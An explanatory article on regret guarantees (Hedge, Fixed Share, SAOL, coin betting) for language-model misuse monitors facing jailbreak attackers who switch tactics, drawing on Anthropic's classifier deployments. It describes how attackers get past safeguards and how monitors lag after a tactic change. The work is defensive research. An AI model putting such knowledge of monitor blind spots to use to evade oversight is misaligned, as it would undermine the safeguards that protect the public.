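# Adaptive regret guarantees for safety monitors facing attackers who change tactics

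## What does a misuse monitor do, and what does regret measure?

Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often run a misuse monitor alongside them. The monitor is separate software that reads requests as they arrive and tries to stop the ones that would help somebody do serious harm, such as making a chemical or biological weapon. People who want that kind of help look for ways past the monitor, and when one way stops working they look for another.

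Since the 1950s, theorists in the field now known as online learning have studied a similar problem, which is how well a decision-maker can do over a series of decisions when conditions keep changing unpredictably. They prove guarantees about regret, which is the decision-maker's losses minus the losses it would have had by following some simpler alternative. An adaptive regret guarantee limits regret over every unbroken stretch of time, including the stretch just after an attacker changes methods. How useful this guarantee is to a provider depends on how its monitor works and which alternative the regret compares it with.

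### The monitor and its errors

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards and obtain harmful information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed description of a two-stage monitor against jailbreaks from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The first stage scores every exchange with a linear probe, a classifier that takes very little compute and uses numbers the model already produces while writing its reply. When the score passes a set level, a second classifier, a small language model that takes more compute, scores the same exchange, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores. If the average is high enough, the system refuses the request. Scoring continues while the model writes, so the monitor can stop a reply partway through.

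Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in shadow mode, which records the monitor's decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

Besides refusing a request, a provider can hold a doubtful one for a human reviewer or suspend an account that keeps sending them. But the basic choice is whether to let a request through, and the monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is an attack that it allows, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it blocks or flags. The threshold is the score at which the monitor acts. Lowering it reduces misses but causes more false alarms. To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues first set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and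 then measured how many attacks got through. In the two-stage system, the first threshold can be much lower than the second because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to another check.

False alarms matter a great deal to providers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. But the system also refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues write that these refusals and costs limited how widely it could be deployed. A monitor can therefore refuse only a small share of traffic and cannot block everything that looks odd.

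Attackers gain nothing from an attack that the monitor reliably catches, so they have an obvious reason to change tactics. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as normal for adversaries to respond to a working defence by developing new attacks. Their measurements suggest that even an attacker who has already got through could gain by finding a better jailbreak, because jailbreaks tend to make the model less capable, some much more than others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another.

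Tactics are a useful unit for describing such changes. A tactic is a group of attacks that each available detector either catches or misses together, even if the attacks look quite different to a human reader. A detector is anything the monitor could follow in deciding about a request, such as a classifier, a hand-written rule, or the same classifier at a different threshold.

### Requests as rounds, detectors as experts

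*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces the mathematical problem through a gambler who keeps losing at the races. He decides to let his friends bet for him and splits his money among them according to how well each has been doing. If he knew which friend would turn out luckiest, he would give that friend everything. Because he doesn't know, he wants a rule for dividing the money that leaves him not much worse off at the end of the season than if he had known.

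A monitor with several detectors can be treated as a learner with $N$ experts, one for each detector. In each round, the learner chooses how much to trust each expert, and the environment assigns every expert a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is the average of those losses, weighted by its trust.

| In the theory | In the monitor |
|---|---|
| Round $t$, out of $T$ | One request |
| Learner | The monitor |
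| Expert $i$, out of $N$ | One detector |
| The learner's probabilities $p_{t,i}$ | The chance that the monitor follows detector $i$ on request $t$ |
| Loss $\ell_{t,i}$ | 0 if detector $i$ would have handled the request correctly, more for a miss or a false alarm |
| Environment, or adversary | Everybody who sends requests, attackers included |

The provider chooses the losses, which must lie between 0 and 1. It could assign a loss of 1 to either error, or 1 to a miss and 0.01 to a false alarm if it considers one missed attack as bad as a hundred false alarms. The monitor must also find out after each request whether it was an attack, so that it can calculate the loss of every detector, including those it did not follow. Real monitors learn this about only some requests, and often late.

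Static regret is the monitor's total expected loss minus the total loss of the single detector that did best over the whole period:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i} \;-\; \min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}$$

The detector in the second term is called the comparator. Nobody can identify it until the period is over, and the monitor does not need to know which detector it is. If the monitor's losses add up to 60 and the best detector's add up to 50, the regret is 10. If regret grows more slowly than the number of requests, the average regret per request shrinks towards zero, which theorists count as learning.

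Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, explains why regret compares a monitor with one fixed detector. If the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the best possible strategy is a single fixed choice, so it is natural to measure against that choice. Regret keeps this measure but drops the assumption about the data, so it makes sense for any sequence, even one picked by an opponent. Orabona warns, however, that once the sequence is arbitrary, it is no longer clear that a single fixed choice is a good benchmark.

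### Hedge

A monitor's choice of detector must be unpredictable. Orabona shows why with two experts and an adversary who knows which one the learner will follow next. In each round, the adversary gives that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$, while the better expert has lost at most $T/2$, so the regret is at least $T/2$. For a monitor, this adversary is an attacker who always knows which detector will run next and sends what that detector misses. Picking the detector at random prevents this, because the attacker may know the odds but has to choose an attack before the detector is drawn.

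The standard algorithm that does this is Freund and Schapire's Hedge, also known as exponential weights. In the form given in Elad Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), it runs as follows for a monitor:

1. Before the first request, give each of the $N$ detectors a weight of 1.
2. When a request arrives, draw one detector at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and do what it recommends.
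3. Afterwards, work out the loss $\ell_{t,i}$ of every detector on that request.
4. Multiply each detector's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}$, where $\eta$ (the learning rate) is a small positive number. Go back to step 2.

A detector loses a fixed fraction of its weight each time it makes an error. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a loss of 1 per error, a detector that has made ten more errors than another has 37% of the other's weight, and one that has made fifty more has less than 1%.

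The guarantee has a short proof, which works by following the total weight. The total starts at $N$. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of the best detector alone, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that detector's losses add up to $L^*$. So the logarithm of the total has fallen by at most $\eta L^* + \ln N$. Meanwhile every round in which the monitor expects to lose something pushes the total down. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard fact about bounded random quantities, for this step: if the monitor's expected loss in a round is $\hat{\ell}_t$, the logarithm of the total falls by at least $\eta\hat{\ell}_t - \eta^2/8$. Add this up over $T$ rounds, set it against the most that the logarithm can have fallen, and divide by $\eta$:

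$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\,T}{8}$$

A small learning rate makes the first term large, because the monitor takes too long to drop bad detectors. A large one inflates the second, because the monitor overreacts to single errors. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and the bound becomes

$$R_T \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

For 1,000 rounds and two detectors, the bound is about 19. It grows slowly with the number of detectors, so going from two to sixteen only doubles it.

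Freund and Schapire's proof assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1. The traffic need not follow any distribution or resemble the previous day's, and the attacks may come in bursts or from a single determined opponent who knows the weights. This makes the bound attractive for security, because an attacker can deliberately violate any statistical model of their behaviour.

The bound is also about as good as it can be. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, construct adversaries that force Hedge to a regret of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, so no proof can lower the bound for Hedge, and no other algorithm can improve on its order of growth. However, the worst-case bound is pessimistic in easy cases. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, study a version whose learning rate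 falls as $2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$. It does not need to know $T$ in advance, but its worst-case bound is slightly larger, at $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. If the losses are independent draws from one distribution, and one expert beats all the others by an average of $\Delta$ per round, its regret never exceeds $(4\ln N + 25)/\Delta$, however long it runs. Hedge with a constant learning rate does not share this advantage. The result does not cover losses whose distribution changes over time.

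### Why the best single detector is the wrong target

In this example, the first 500 of 1,000 attacks use one tactic and the last 500 use another. Detector A catches every attack of the first tactic and none of the second, and detector B does the reverse. We count a loss of 1 for each missed attack and ignore harmless requests.

Either detector misses 500 attacks if used throughout, so the best single detector in hindsight has a loss of 500. A monitor with zero static regret may therefore also miss 500 attacks, which is half of them.

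When Hedge runs on this sequence with its tuned learning rate of about 0.074, the monitor quickly puts nearly all its weight on detector A and misses 9.6 attacks on average in the first half. By the end of that half, B's weight has fallen to about $10^{-16}$ of A's. After the tactic changes, A loses weight with every miss, but its lead is 500 attacks, so B's weight doesn't catch up until the very end. The monitor therefore misses 490.9 of the 500 attacks in the second half. Its total is 500.5 misses, so its static regret is only half an attack, far below the guaranteed limit of 19, even though it misses almost every attack after the change.

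A monitor that detected the change and switched to B after ten misses would have a static regret of about −490. Static regret can be negative, but the guarantee does not ensure that it will be.

Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) point out in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that static regret relies on the assumption that a single strategy does reasonably well from beginning to end. This assumption fails when different strategies are good in different periods, which will happen routinely with attackers who abandon whatever stops working. Two other measures address this problem. Shifting regret uses a stronger comparator, the best sequence of detectors that switches a limited number of times, while adaptive regret is a finer measure that evaluates the monitor over every time interval separately. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe shifting regret as much harder to minimize than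 static regret.

### A running example

An example with two detectors and one change of tactics is enough to show the problem but too small to test a remedy. A more realistic case has 1,000,000 requests over 100 days, including 1,000 attacks. The attackers change tactics five times, and the monitor can choose from 16 detectors, for example four classifiers at four thresholds each.

That makes 10,000 requests a day, ten of them attacks. The five changes divide the period into six stretches. If these are equally long, each lasts just under 17 days and contains about 167 attacks, so a monitor that needs fifty misses to notice a change would miss nearly a third of the attacks in each new stretch. The share of attacks, one request in a thousand, is a round number, not an estimate of what any provider sees. With a refusal budget equal to the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured,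 a monitor would stop 500 of the million requests. Even if all 500 were attacks, another 500 attacks would get through.

Running all sixteen detectors and blocking whatever any of them flags would remove the need to choose, but the false alarms would add up. In the two-detector case this works very well, since A and B together catch everything. But if each of the sixteen wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and they rarely flag the same ones, the combination blocks close to 0.8% of harmless requests, or about 8,000. This is twice the rate that held back the first version of Anthropic's system. Milder combinations, such as Anthropic's averaging of two scores, do better. The theory treats any such combination as one more detector on the list, with its own misses and false alarms. The monitor still has to choose as long as no detector on the list is good enough against every tactic at a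 false alarm rate that the provider can accept.

### Attackers who react and attackers who do not

The example leaves open why the attackers change tactics when they do. The five changes may happen because somebody publishes a new jailbreak on a forum, people copy it for a few weeks, and then another one appears. The sequence of attacks would then be the same whatever the monitor did, and the attacker would be called oblivious. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) describes an oblivious adversary as one that chooses the whole sequence of losses in advance, possibly at random.

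A reactive attacker chooses the next attack after seeing the monitor's past decisions, and may switch tactics after too many refusals. The pattern that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which working defences prompt new attacks, is reactive. A person probing a live system for hours is also reactive, almost by definition. Real traffic presumably includes both attackers who react to the monitor and attackers who don't.

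In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), the loss in round $t$ depends only on the learner's choice in that round if the attacker is oblivious, but may depend on the entire history of choices if the attacker is reactive.

Hedge's bound still holds when the attacker reacts to the monitor, because the proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from. But the regret it bounds is harder to interpret. With an oblivious attacker, "detector B would have missed only 50 attacks" describes what would have happened had the provider used B all along. If the attacker is reactive, it only describes how B would have done on the attacks that came in response to the monitor's actual behaviour, and using B would have drawn different attacks. Arora and colleagues conclude that ordinary regret then loses much of its meaning.

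The field uses "adaptive" for both the opponent and the standard an algorithm is measured against. Arora and colleagues, like most theorists, call the reactive attacker an "adaptive adversary". Daniely and colleagues call an algorithm "strongly adaptive" when its regret is small on every stretch of time. The shared word makes it easy to overlook that an algorithm can have excellent adaptive regret while the provider learns very little from its comparator about an adaptive adversary. It is safer to keep "adaptive" for the regret and "reactive" for the attacker.

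## How can a monitor keep up when attackers change tactics?

Hedge recovers slowly from a change of tactics because it lets a detector's weight shrink without limit. A monitor can avoid this by keeping every detector's weight above a minimum, or by regularly restarting part of itself so that this part uses only recent data. Both methods have proven guarantees, which assume that the provider learns the truth about each request right after the monitor handles it.

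### Shifting regret

Shifting regret compares the monitor with the best sequence of detectors that changes at most $m$ times:

$$R_T^{(m)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i} \;-\; \min_{\substack{i_1,\dots,i_T\\ \text{at most } m \text{ switches}}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i_t}$$

With $m=0$, shifting regret is the same as static regret. In the two-detector example, the sequence that uses A for the first 500 attacks and B for the other 500 switches once and misses nothing. Hedge's static regret was half an attack, but its shifting regret for $m=1$ is 500.5, the total number of attacks it missed. A small bound on shifting regret would rule out this failure.

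Hedge has no such bound. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) notes that plain multiplicative weights, the family Hedge belongs to, cannot achieve a meaningful guarantee against a switching comparator, but a small change to the algorithm is enough to get one.

### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed the change that became standard. Their algorithm, Fixed Share, adds one step to Hedge. The monitor starts with equal weights and draws a detector for each request as before. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) give in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, it then updates the weights in two steps:

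1. Loss update: multiply each detector's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}$, as in Hedge. Call the result $v_i$.
2. Sharing: take a small fraction $a$ of every detector's weight, pool it, and divide the pool equally among all $N$ detectors. The new weight of detector $i$ is $(1-a)\,v_i + \frac{a}{N}\sum_j v_j$.

This is Hedge when $a=0$. If $a$ is positive, each detector ends every round with at least $a/N$ of the total weight, however badly it has done.

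A monitor can also create this floor without sharing. After each loss update, it raises any weight that has fallen below a minimum and adjusts the others to compensate. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analysed the two methods together and found essentially the same guarantees for both, with a slight advantage for sharing.

### How long recovery takes

Suppose detector A has made 500 more errors than detector B when the attackers switch to a tactic that A catches and B misses. Under Hedge, A's weight is then $e^{-500\eta}$ times B's, and each further error by B multiplies that ratio by $e^{\eta}$. B must therefore make 500 more errors before the two weights are equal, whatever the learning rate $\eta$.

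Under Fixed Share, the length of a detector's losing streak makes almost no difference to how quickly it recovers. With 16 detectors, a learning rate of 0.5 and $a = 0.00001$, the detector's share of the total weight cannot fall below $0.00001/16$, or one part in 1.6 million. Each attack that it catches and its rival misses multiplies its weight relative to the rival's by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. Since $\ln(1{,}600{,}000)/0.5$ is 28.6, it catches up after at most 29 such attacks, even after a year of failures.

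This calculation overestimates recovery time because it leaves out the sharing that happens on harmless requests. When all detectors handle a harmless request correctly, the loss update changes nothing, but the sharing step still moves a little weight from the leader to the others. If there are about a thousand such requests between attacks, they give each trailing detector about 1/1,600 of the total weight. The detector then catches up after about 12 attacks instead of 29.

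### The price of each switch

For any choice of $a$ and $\eta$, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the regret of Fixed Share against any sequence with $m$ switches is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} \;+\; \frac{m}{\eta}\ln\frac{N}{a} \;+\; \frac{T-m-1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{1-a} \;+\; \frac{\eta\,T}{8}$$

Two of these terms also appear in the bound for Hedge. The term with $m$ adds $\ln(N/a)/\eta$ for each switch, which equals the recovery time just calculated. The term with $T-m-1$, roughly $aT/\eta$, is the extra loss from sharing when nothing changes, because the monitor keeps giving weight to poor detectors. A larger $a$ makes recovery faster but increases this loss.

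If the provider knows the number of requests and the number of switches in advance, the best choice is $a = m/(T-1)$, together with

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8}{T}\Big((m+1)\ln N+(T-1)\,H\big(\tfrac{m}{T-1}\big)\Big)}$$

Here $H(x) = -x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x)$ is the binary entropy. The bound becomes

$$R_T^{(m)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\Big((m+1)\ln N+(T-1)\,H\big(\tfrac{m}{T-1}\big)\Big)}$$

The part with $\ln N$ comes from not knowing which detector is best in each of the $m+1$ phases, and the entropy part comes from not knowing when the switches happen. When switches are rare, the entropy part is close to $m\ln(T/m)+m$, so twice as many switches make it slightly less than twice as large.

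In the two-detector example, with $T=1{,}000$ and $m=1$, the best settings are $a\approx 0.001$ and $\eta\approx 0.27$, and the bound is 68. The comparator misses nothing, so the monitor misses at most 68 of the 1,000 attacks in expectation. On this sequence it misses about 26, compared with 500.5 under Hedge.

But the settings with the best guarantee recover more slowly than some others. For a million requests, 16 detectors and five switches, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.026 and $a = 0.000005$. With these settings, the calculation that gave 29 attacks gives about 580, before counting any help from quiet requests. A learning rate of 0.5 recovers much faster, but it makes the last term of the general bound $T/16$, or one loss for every 16 requests. That bound is useless when only one request in a thousand is an attack. The small learning rate protects the monitor against sequences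 in which the detectors' errors are close to random and a fast learner would react to noise. A provider may reasonably prefer a faster setting if it believes its detectors differ sharply on each tactic, but it is then relying on that belief rather than on the theorem.

### Why sixteen weights are enough

The proof of the bound treats every possible sequence of detectors as an expert in its own right. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi count the sequences with at most $m$ switches and find no more than

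$$N^{m+1}\,e^{(T-1)H(m/(T-1))}$$

Running Hedge on all $M$ of these sequences would give a regret of at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln M}$, and substituting their count for $M$ gives exactly the Fixed Share bound. Running Hedge directly would be infeasible, because with 16 detectors, a million requests and up to five switches, there are about $10^{35}$ sequences.

Fixed Share does an equivalent calculation with 16 weights. We can generate a random sequence of detectors by drawing the first at random and then, before each later request, keeping the current detector with probability $1-a$ and otherwise drawing a new one from all $N$. This gives every sequence a starting probability, which is very small for sequences with many switches. We then run Hedge with these probabilities as the starting weights. Two sequences that use the same detector at the present request have the same probability of each future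 continuation, so the algorithm can add their weights together and discard their histories. This leaves one weight per detector, which the algorithm updates using exactly the loss update and the sharing step.

Herbster and Warmuth also describe a version called Variable Share, in which a detector loses weight to the others only when it makes an error, so an accurate detector keeps its weight through long quiet periods. In Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for this version, the term due to sharing depends on the comparator's total loss instead of the number of requests, though each switch can add up to one unit of loss. The bound is much tighter when some sequence of detectors with few switches makes hardly any errors. The drawback for a monitor is that quiet requests no longer help a trailing detector recover.

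### Adaptive regret

Fixed Share's guarantee has two weaknesses. First, the provider must choose $m$ in advance, without knowing how often attackers will change tactics. Second, shifting regret is a total for the whole period, so a monitor could do very badly for a week and make up for it by beating the comparator at other times.

Hazan and Seshadhri (2007), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization*, proposed a measure without these weaknesses. Adaptive regret is the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds:

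$$\max_{1\le r\le s\le T}\;\left(\sum_{t=r}^{s}\sum_{i} p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}-\min_i\sum_{t=r}^{s}\ell_{t,i}\right)$$

The comparator can be a different detector for each stretch of requests. If attackers use one tactic from the 300th request to the 900th, the monitor has to do nearly as well over those requests as the detector that suits that tactic. The guarantee doesn't require specifying in advance when the stretch begins or ends.

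A small adaptive regret implies a small shifting regret. If regret is at most $R$ on every stretch, it is at most $(m+1)R$ against a sequence of detectors with $m$ switches, because such a sequence consists of $m+1$ stretches with one detector each. A small shifting regret does not imply a small adaptive regret, because negative regret on some stretches can offset a large positive regret on others, as Hazan and Seshadhri (2009) point out in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*.

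One method keeps adaptive regret small by running many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, each starting at a different time and using only what happens after that. A second algorithm, similar to Fixed Share, sets the weight given to each copy. Keeping a copy for every past round would soon become too slow, so a faster version discards most of them and keeps a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$. In a share-trading test, with portfolios drawn from 50 stocks in the S&P 500 over 1,000 trading days, the adaptive version earned one to two percentage points a year more than the same algorithm without restarts.

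For losses like a monitor's, this method achieves an adaptive regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. No method can do better than order $\sqrt T$, because the whole period counts as one of the stretches and an opponent can always force a regret of that order over $T$ rounds. Regret on a stretch of 500 requests can never exceed 500, since the loss on each request is at most 1. If $T$ is a million, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, so a monitor could let through every attack in those 500 requests and still satisfy a bound of 1,000. An adaptive regret bound therefore guarantees nothing useful on stretches shorter than about $\sqrt T$, and this threshold rises the longer the monitor runs. A provider that wants a guarantee for the first hours after a change of tactics needs a bound that shrinks with the length of the stretch.

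Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz introduced strongly adaptive regret, which is, for each length $\tau$, the largest regret over all stretches of exactly $\tau$ rounds. They call an algorithm strongly adaptive if, for every $\tau$, this regret is within a factor polynomial in $\log T$ of the best that any algorithm could achieve if it faced those $\tau$ rounds alone. For a monitor choosing among detectors, the target is a regret of order $\sqrt\tau$ on every stretch of length $\tau$.

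Fixed Share can meet this target for one length at a time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if the provider picks a length $\tau_0$ and tunes $a$ and $\eta$ to it, the regret on every stretch of up to $\tau_0$ requests is at most $\sqrt{(\tau_0/2)\ln(eN\tau_0)}$. On much shorter stretches, this bound is again too large to be useful. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy et al., 2014) reports that restarted algorithms turn out to be Fixed Share, as does a method that adds virtual experts which stay inactive until some starting time.

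### SAOL

To cover all lengths at once, Daniely and colleagues run learners with many different lifetimes side by side. Their algorithm is called SAOL, short for Strongly Adaptive Online Learner, and it can use any ordinary learning algorithm as its building block. With Hedge, it works as follows:

1. Divide the requests into blocks of length 1, again into blocks of length 2, again into blocks of length 4, and so on through the powers of two. The blocks of length $2^k$ begin at every multiple of $2^k$.
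2. At the start of each block $J$, start a new copy of Hedge with equal weights on all detectors, and give the copy itself a weight of $\eta_J=\min\{1/2,\,1/\sqrt{|J|}\}$, where $|J|$ is the block's length. Delete the copy when the block ends.
3. When a request arrives, draw one of the running copies with probability proportional to its weight, let that copy draw a detector, and do what the detector recommends.
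4. Afterwards, update the weights inside every copy in the usual way. Then compare each copy with the monitor as a whole. If $r$ is the monitor's expected loss minus the copy's, multiply the copy's weight by $1+\eta_J\,r$.

Each request belongs to one block of every length that has begun, so $\lfloor\log_2 t\rfloor+1$ copies are running at request $t$. At the millionth request that is 20 copies, and with 16 detectors the monitor keeps 320 detector weights and 20 weights for the copies. Maintaining these weights takes far less computation than running even one small classifier.

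After a change of tactics, the copies that started long ago still give the most weight to the old detector, as Hedge did in the two-detector example. But a new copy starts every 1,024 requests for blocks of that length, and more often for shorter blocks, so before long one copy has seen only the new tactic. That copy makes fewer errors than the monitor as a whole, so its weight rises and the monitor follows it more often. When tactics are stable, older copies do better because they have had more time to find the best detector and a few errors affect them less.

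Daniely and colleagues prove a bound for every stretch. Suppose the building block has a regret of at most $C\sqrt{T}$ over any $T$ rounds. For Hedge, $C$ can be $\sqrt{(\ln N)/2}$, because each copy knows the length of its block and can use the best learning rate for it. Then on every stretch of length $\tau$ that ends at request $s$, the regret of SAOL is at most

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2-1}\,C\sqrt{\tau}\;+\;40\,\log_2(s+1)\sqrt{\tau}$$

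The bound holds for all stretches at once, and the algorithm uses neither the number of switches nor the total number of requests. The bound depends on how long the monitor has been running only through a slowly growing logarithm.

### Why the SAOL bound holds

The proof starts with stretches that are blocks. On a block $J$, the monitor's regret is how much worse it does than the copy that ran on $J$, plus how much worse that copy does than the best detector on $J$. The ordinary Hedge bound limits the second term, since the copy started when the block did. The remaining step is to show that the monitor does nearly as well as the copy.

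Daniely and colleagues prove this by tracking a total weight, as in the proof for Hedge. Each copy has a bookkeeping weight that starts at 1, is multiplied by $1+\eta_J\,r$ in each round the copy is active, and stays fixed afterwards. The monitor's expected loss is the average of the active copies' losses, weighted by the chance that it follows each one. The weight gained by copies that did better than the monitor therefore exactly cancels the weight lost by copies that did worse. The total grows only when new copies are added, and after $t$ rounds it is at most $t(\log_2 t+1)$.

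No single copy's bookkeeping weight can exceed the total, so its logarithm is at most about $2\log_2(s+1)$ at the end of the block. But if the copy beat the monitor by a total of $G$ losses over the block, its weight must have grown. The inequality $\ln(1+x)\ge x-x^2$ shows that the logarithm is at least $\eta_J(G-\eta_J|J|)$. Put these together and solve for $G$:

$$G\;\le\;\eta_J\,|J|+\frac{2\log_2(s+1)}{\eta_J}$$

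With $\eta_J=1/\sqrt{|J|}$, both terms are of order $\sqrt{|J|}$ apart from the logarithm, and their sum is at most $5\log_2(s+1)\sqrt{|J|}$. (The shortest blocks use $\eta_J = 1/2$, for which the same limit holds.)

Every stretch can be cut into blocks whose lengths first grow and then shrink, at least doubling on the way up and halving on the way down. For example, requests 1 to 30 split into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The regret on the stretch is at most the sum of the regrets on its blocks. Because the lengths shrink so quickly on either side of the middle, the sum of their square roots is at most $8\sqrt\tau$, and multiplying this 8 by 5 gives the 40 in the bound.

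This argument uses the loss of every detector on every request, because each copy updates all its weights after each one. Daniely and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive if it receives only the loss of the detector it followed.

### From stretches back to switches

A strongly adaptive bound leads to a good shifting bound by simple addition. A comparator with $m$ switches divides the requests into $m+1$ phases of lengths $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{m+1}$, which add up to $T$, and it uses a single detector in each phase. If the regret on every stretch of length $\tau$ is at most $c\sqrt{\tau}$, where $c$ includes the logarithms, then

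$$R_T^{(m)}\;\le\;c\sum_{k=1}^{m+1}\sqrt{\tau_k}\;\le\;c\sqrt{(m+1)\,T}$$

The second inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz and holds with equality when all phases have the same length. The regret bound therefore grows with the square root of the number of phases. Ordinary adaptive regret gives only a bound proportional to $m+1$, because it uses the same limit for every phase, however short.

SAOL achieves this for every $m$ without needing $m$ as an input, but its regret bound has a larger logarithmic factor than Fixed Share's. *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and Wright, 2017) removes the excess by changing the rule that sets the copies' weights, while keeping the blocks and the copies.

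In their method, each copy has an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the copy will do better than the monitor. The outcome of each bet is the monitor's loss minus the copy's loss, a number between −1 and 1. In one version, the gambler stakes a fraction of current wealth equal to the copy's average advantage so far, so if the copy has been ahead by 0.1 per round, the gambler bets about a tenth of that wealth. The monitor then gives no trust to copies that are behind and trusts each of the others in proportion to the amount its gambler has staked, multiplied by a starting weight that is larger for blocks that begin early.

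The proof again relies on a total that cannot grow. The monitor's loss is an average over the copies it gives weight to, so the gamblers together cannot make a profit, and none can become very rich. A gambler whose copy beats the monitor by a total of $G$ over $n$ rounds ends up with roughly $e^{G^2/2n}$ units. This must stay below a limit that grows only as a power of the number of rounds, so $G$ cannot be much larger than $\sqrt{n\log s}$, where $s$ is the current round. The method needs no learning rate for weighting the copies.

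For a stretch of length $\tau$ ending at request $s$, Jun and colleagues replace the second term of the SAOL bound with

$$8\sqrt{\tau\,(7\ln s+5)}$$

At the millionth request, the factor in front of $\sqrt\tau$ is about 81, compared with about 800 for SAOL. A bound of $c\sqrt\tau$ is informative only if $\tau$ is greater than $c^2$, so if we count only this term, the shortest stretch with any protection falls from about 640,000 requests to about 6,500.

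Jun and colleagues also compare the shifting regret of several algorithms, ignoring constant factors. One of them, Luo and Schapire's AdaNormalHedge.TV, achieves an equally good bound but has to keep a copy for every past round.

| Algorithm | Shifting regret, up to a constant | Needs to know $m$? | Computation over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Share, tuned to $m$ | $\sqrt{mT(\log N+\log T)}$ | Yes | $NT$ |
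| Fixed Share, not tuned to $m$ | $\sqrt{m^2T(\log N+\log T)}$ | No | $NT$ |
| SAOL with Hedge | $\sqrt{mT(\log N+\log^2 T)}$ | No | $NT\log T$ |
| AdaNormalHedge.TV | $\sqrt{mT(\log N+\log T)}$ | No | $NT^2$ |
| Coin betting | $\sqrt{mT(\log N+\log T)}$ | No | $NT\log T$ |

A second version of the coin-betting method may suit a monitor better. Its bound depends on $L^*$, the total loss of the best detector on the stretch, instead of the stretch's length. The bound is of order $\log s\,\sqrt{L^*\log N}$ plus smaller terms. If one detector handles a week of traffic with almost no errors, $L^*$ is close to zero, even though the week contains tens of thousands of requests. But the bound has no explicit constants, so it cannot be converted into a number of missed attacks.

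Jun and colleagues tested the algorithms 200 times on artificial data with 1,000 experts and 900 rounds, in which the best expert changed after every 300 rounds. Both coin-betting versions did better than AdaNormalHedge.TV, which did better than SAOL. Fixed Share was the slowest to adapt after each change, even though it was tuned with the formulas above and given the true number of rounds and switches. After adapting, it had losses about as low as those of the better coin-betting version and used less computation. The data were random numbers with a clear winner in each phase, so the experiment is a fair test of recovery speed but not of performance on real attacks.

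### Comparators that change every round

Tactics do not always change overnight. One may spread slowly while another fades, and then the ideal response is to shift trust gradually from one detector to another. Dynamic regret allows for this by comparing the monitor with a sequence $u_1,\dots,u_T$ in which each $u_t$ is a full set of probabilities over the detectors and may differ from the one before. The bound then depends on how far the sequence moves in total, which is called its path length:

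$$P=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|u_{t,i}-u_{t-1,i}\right|$$

A complete switch from detector A to detector B adds 1 to the path length. A gradual move over 500 requests, with 0.2% of the trust shifting each time, also adds a total of 1, even though the comparator changes 500 times.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that Fixed Share, without any modification, has a dynamic regret of at most

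$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,(P+1)}{2}\,\ln\frac{e\,N\,T}{P+1}}$$

if the provider tunes it to the right path length. Slow drift is therefore no harder for the monitor than one sudden change of the same total size. This makes sense because the gradual comparator has the same loss as switching from A to B at a random moment during those 500 requests, averaged over all the possible moments. At least one of those single switches must do as well as the average.

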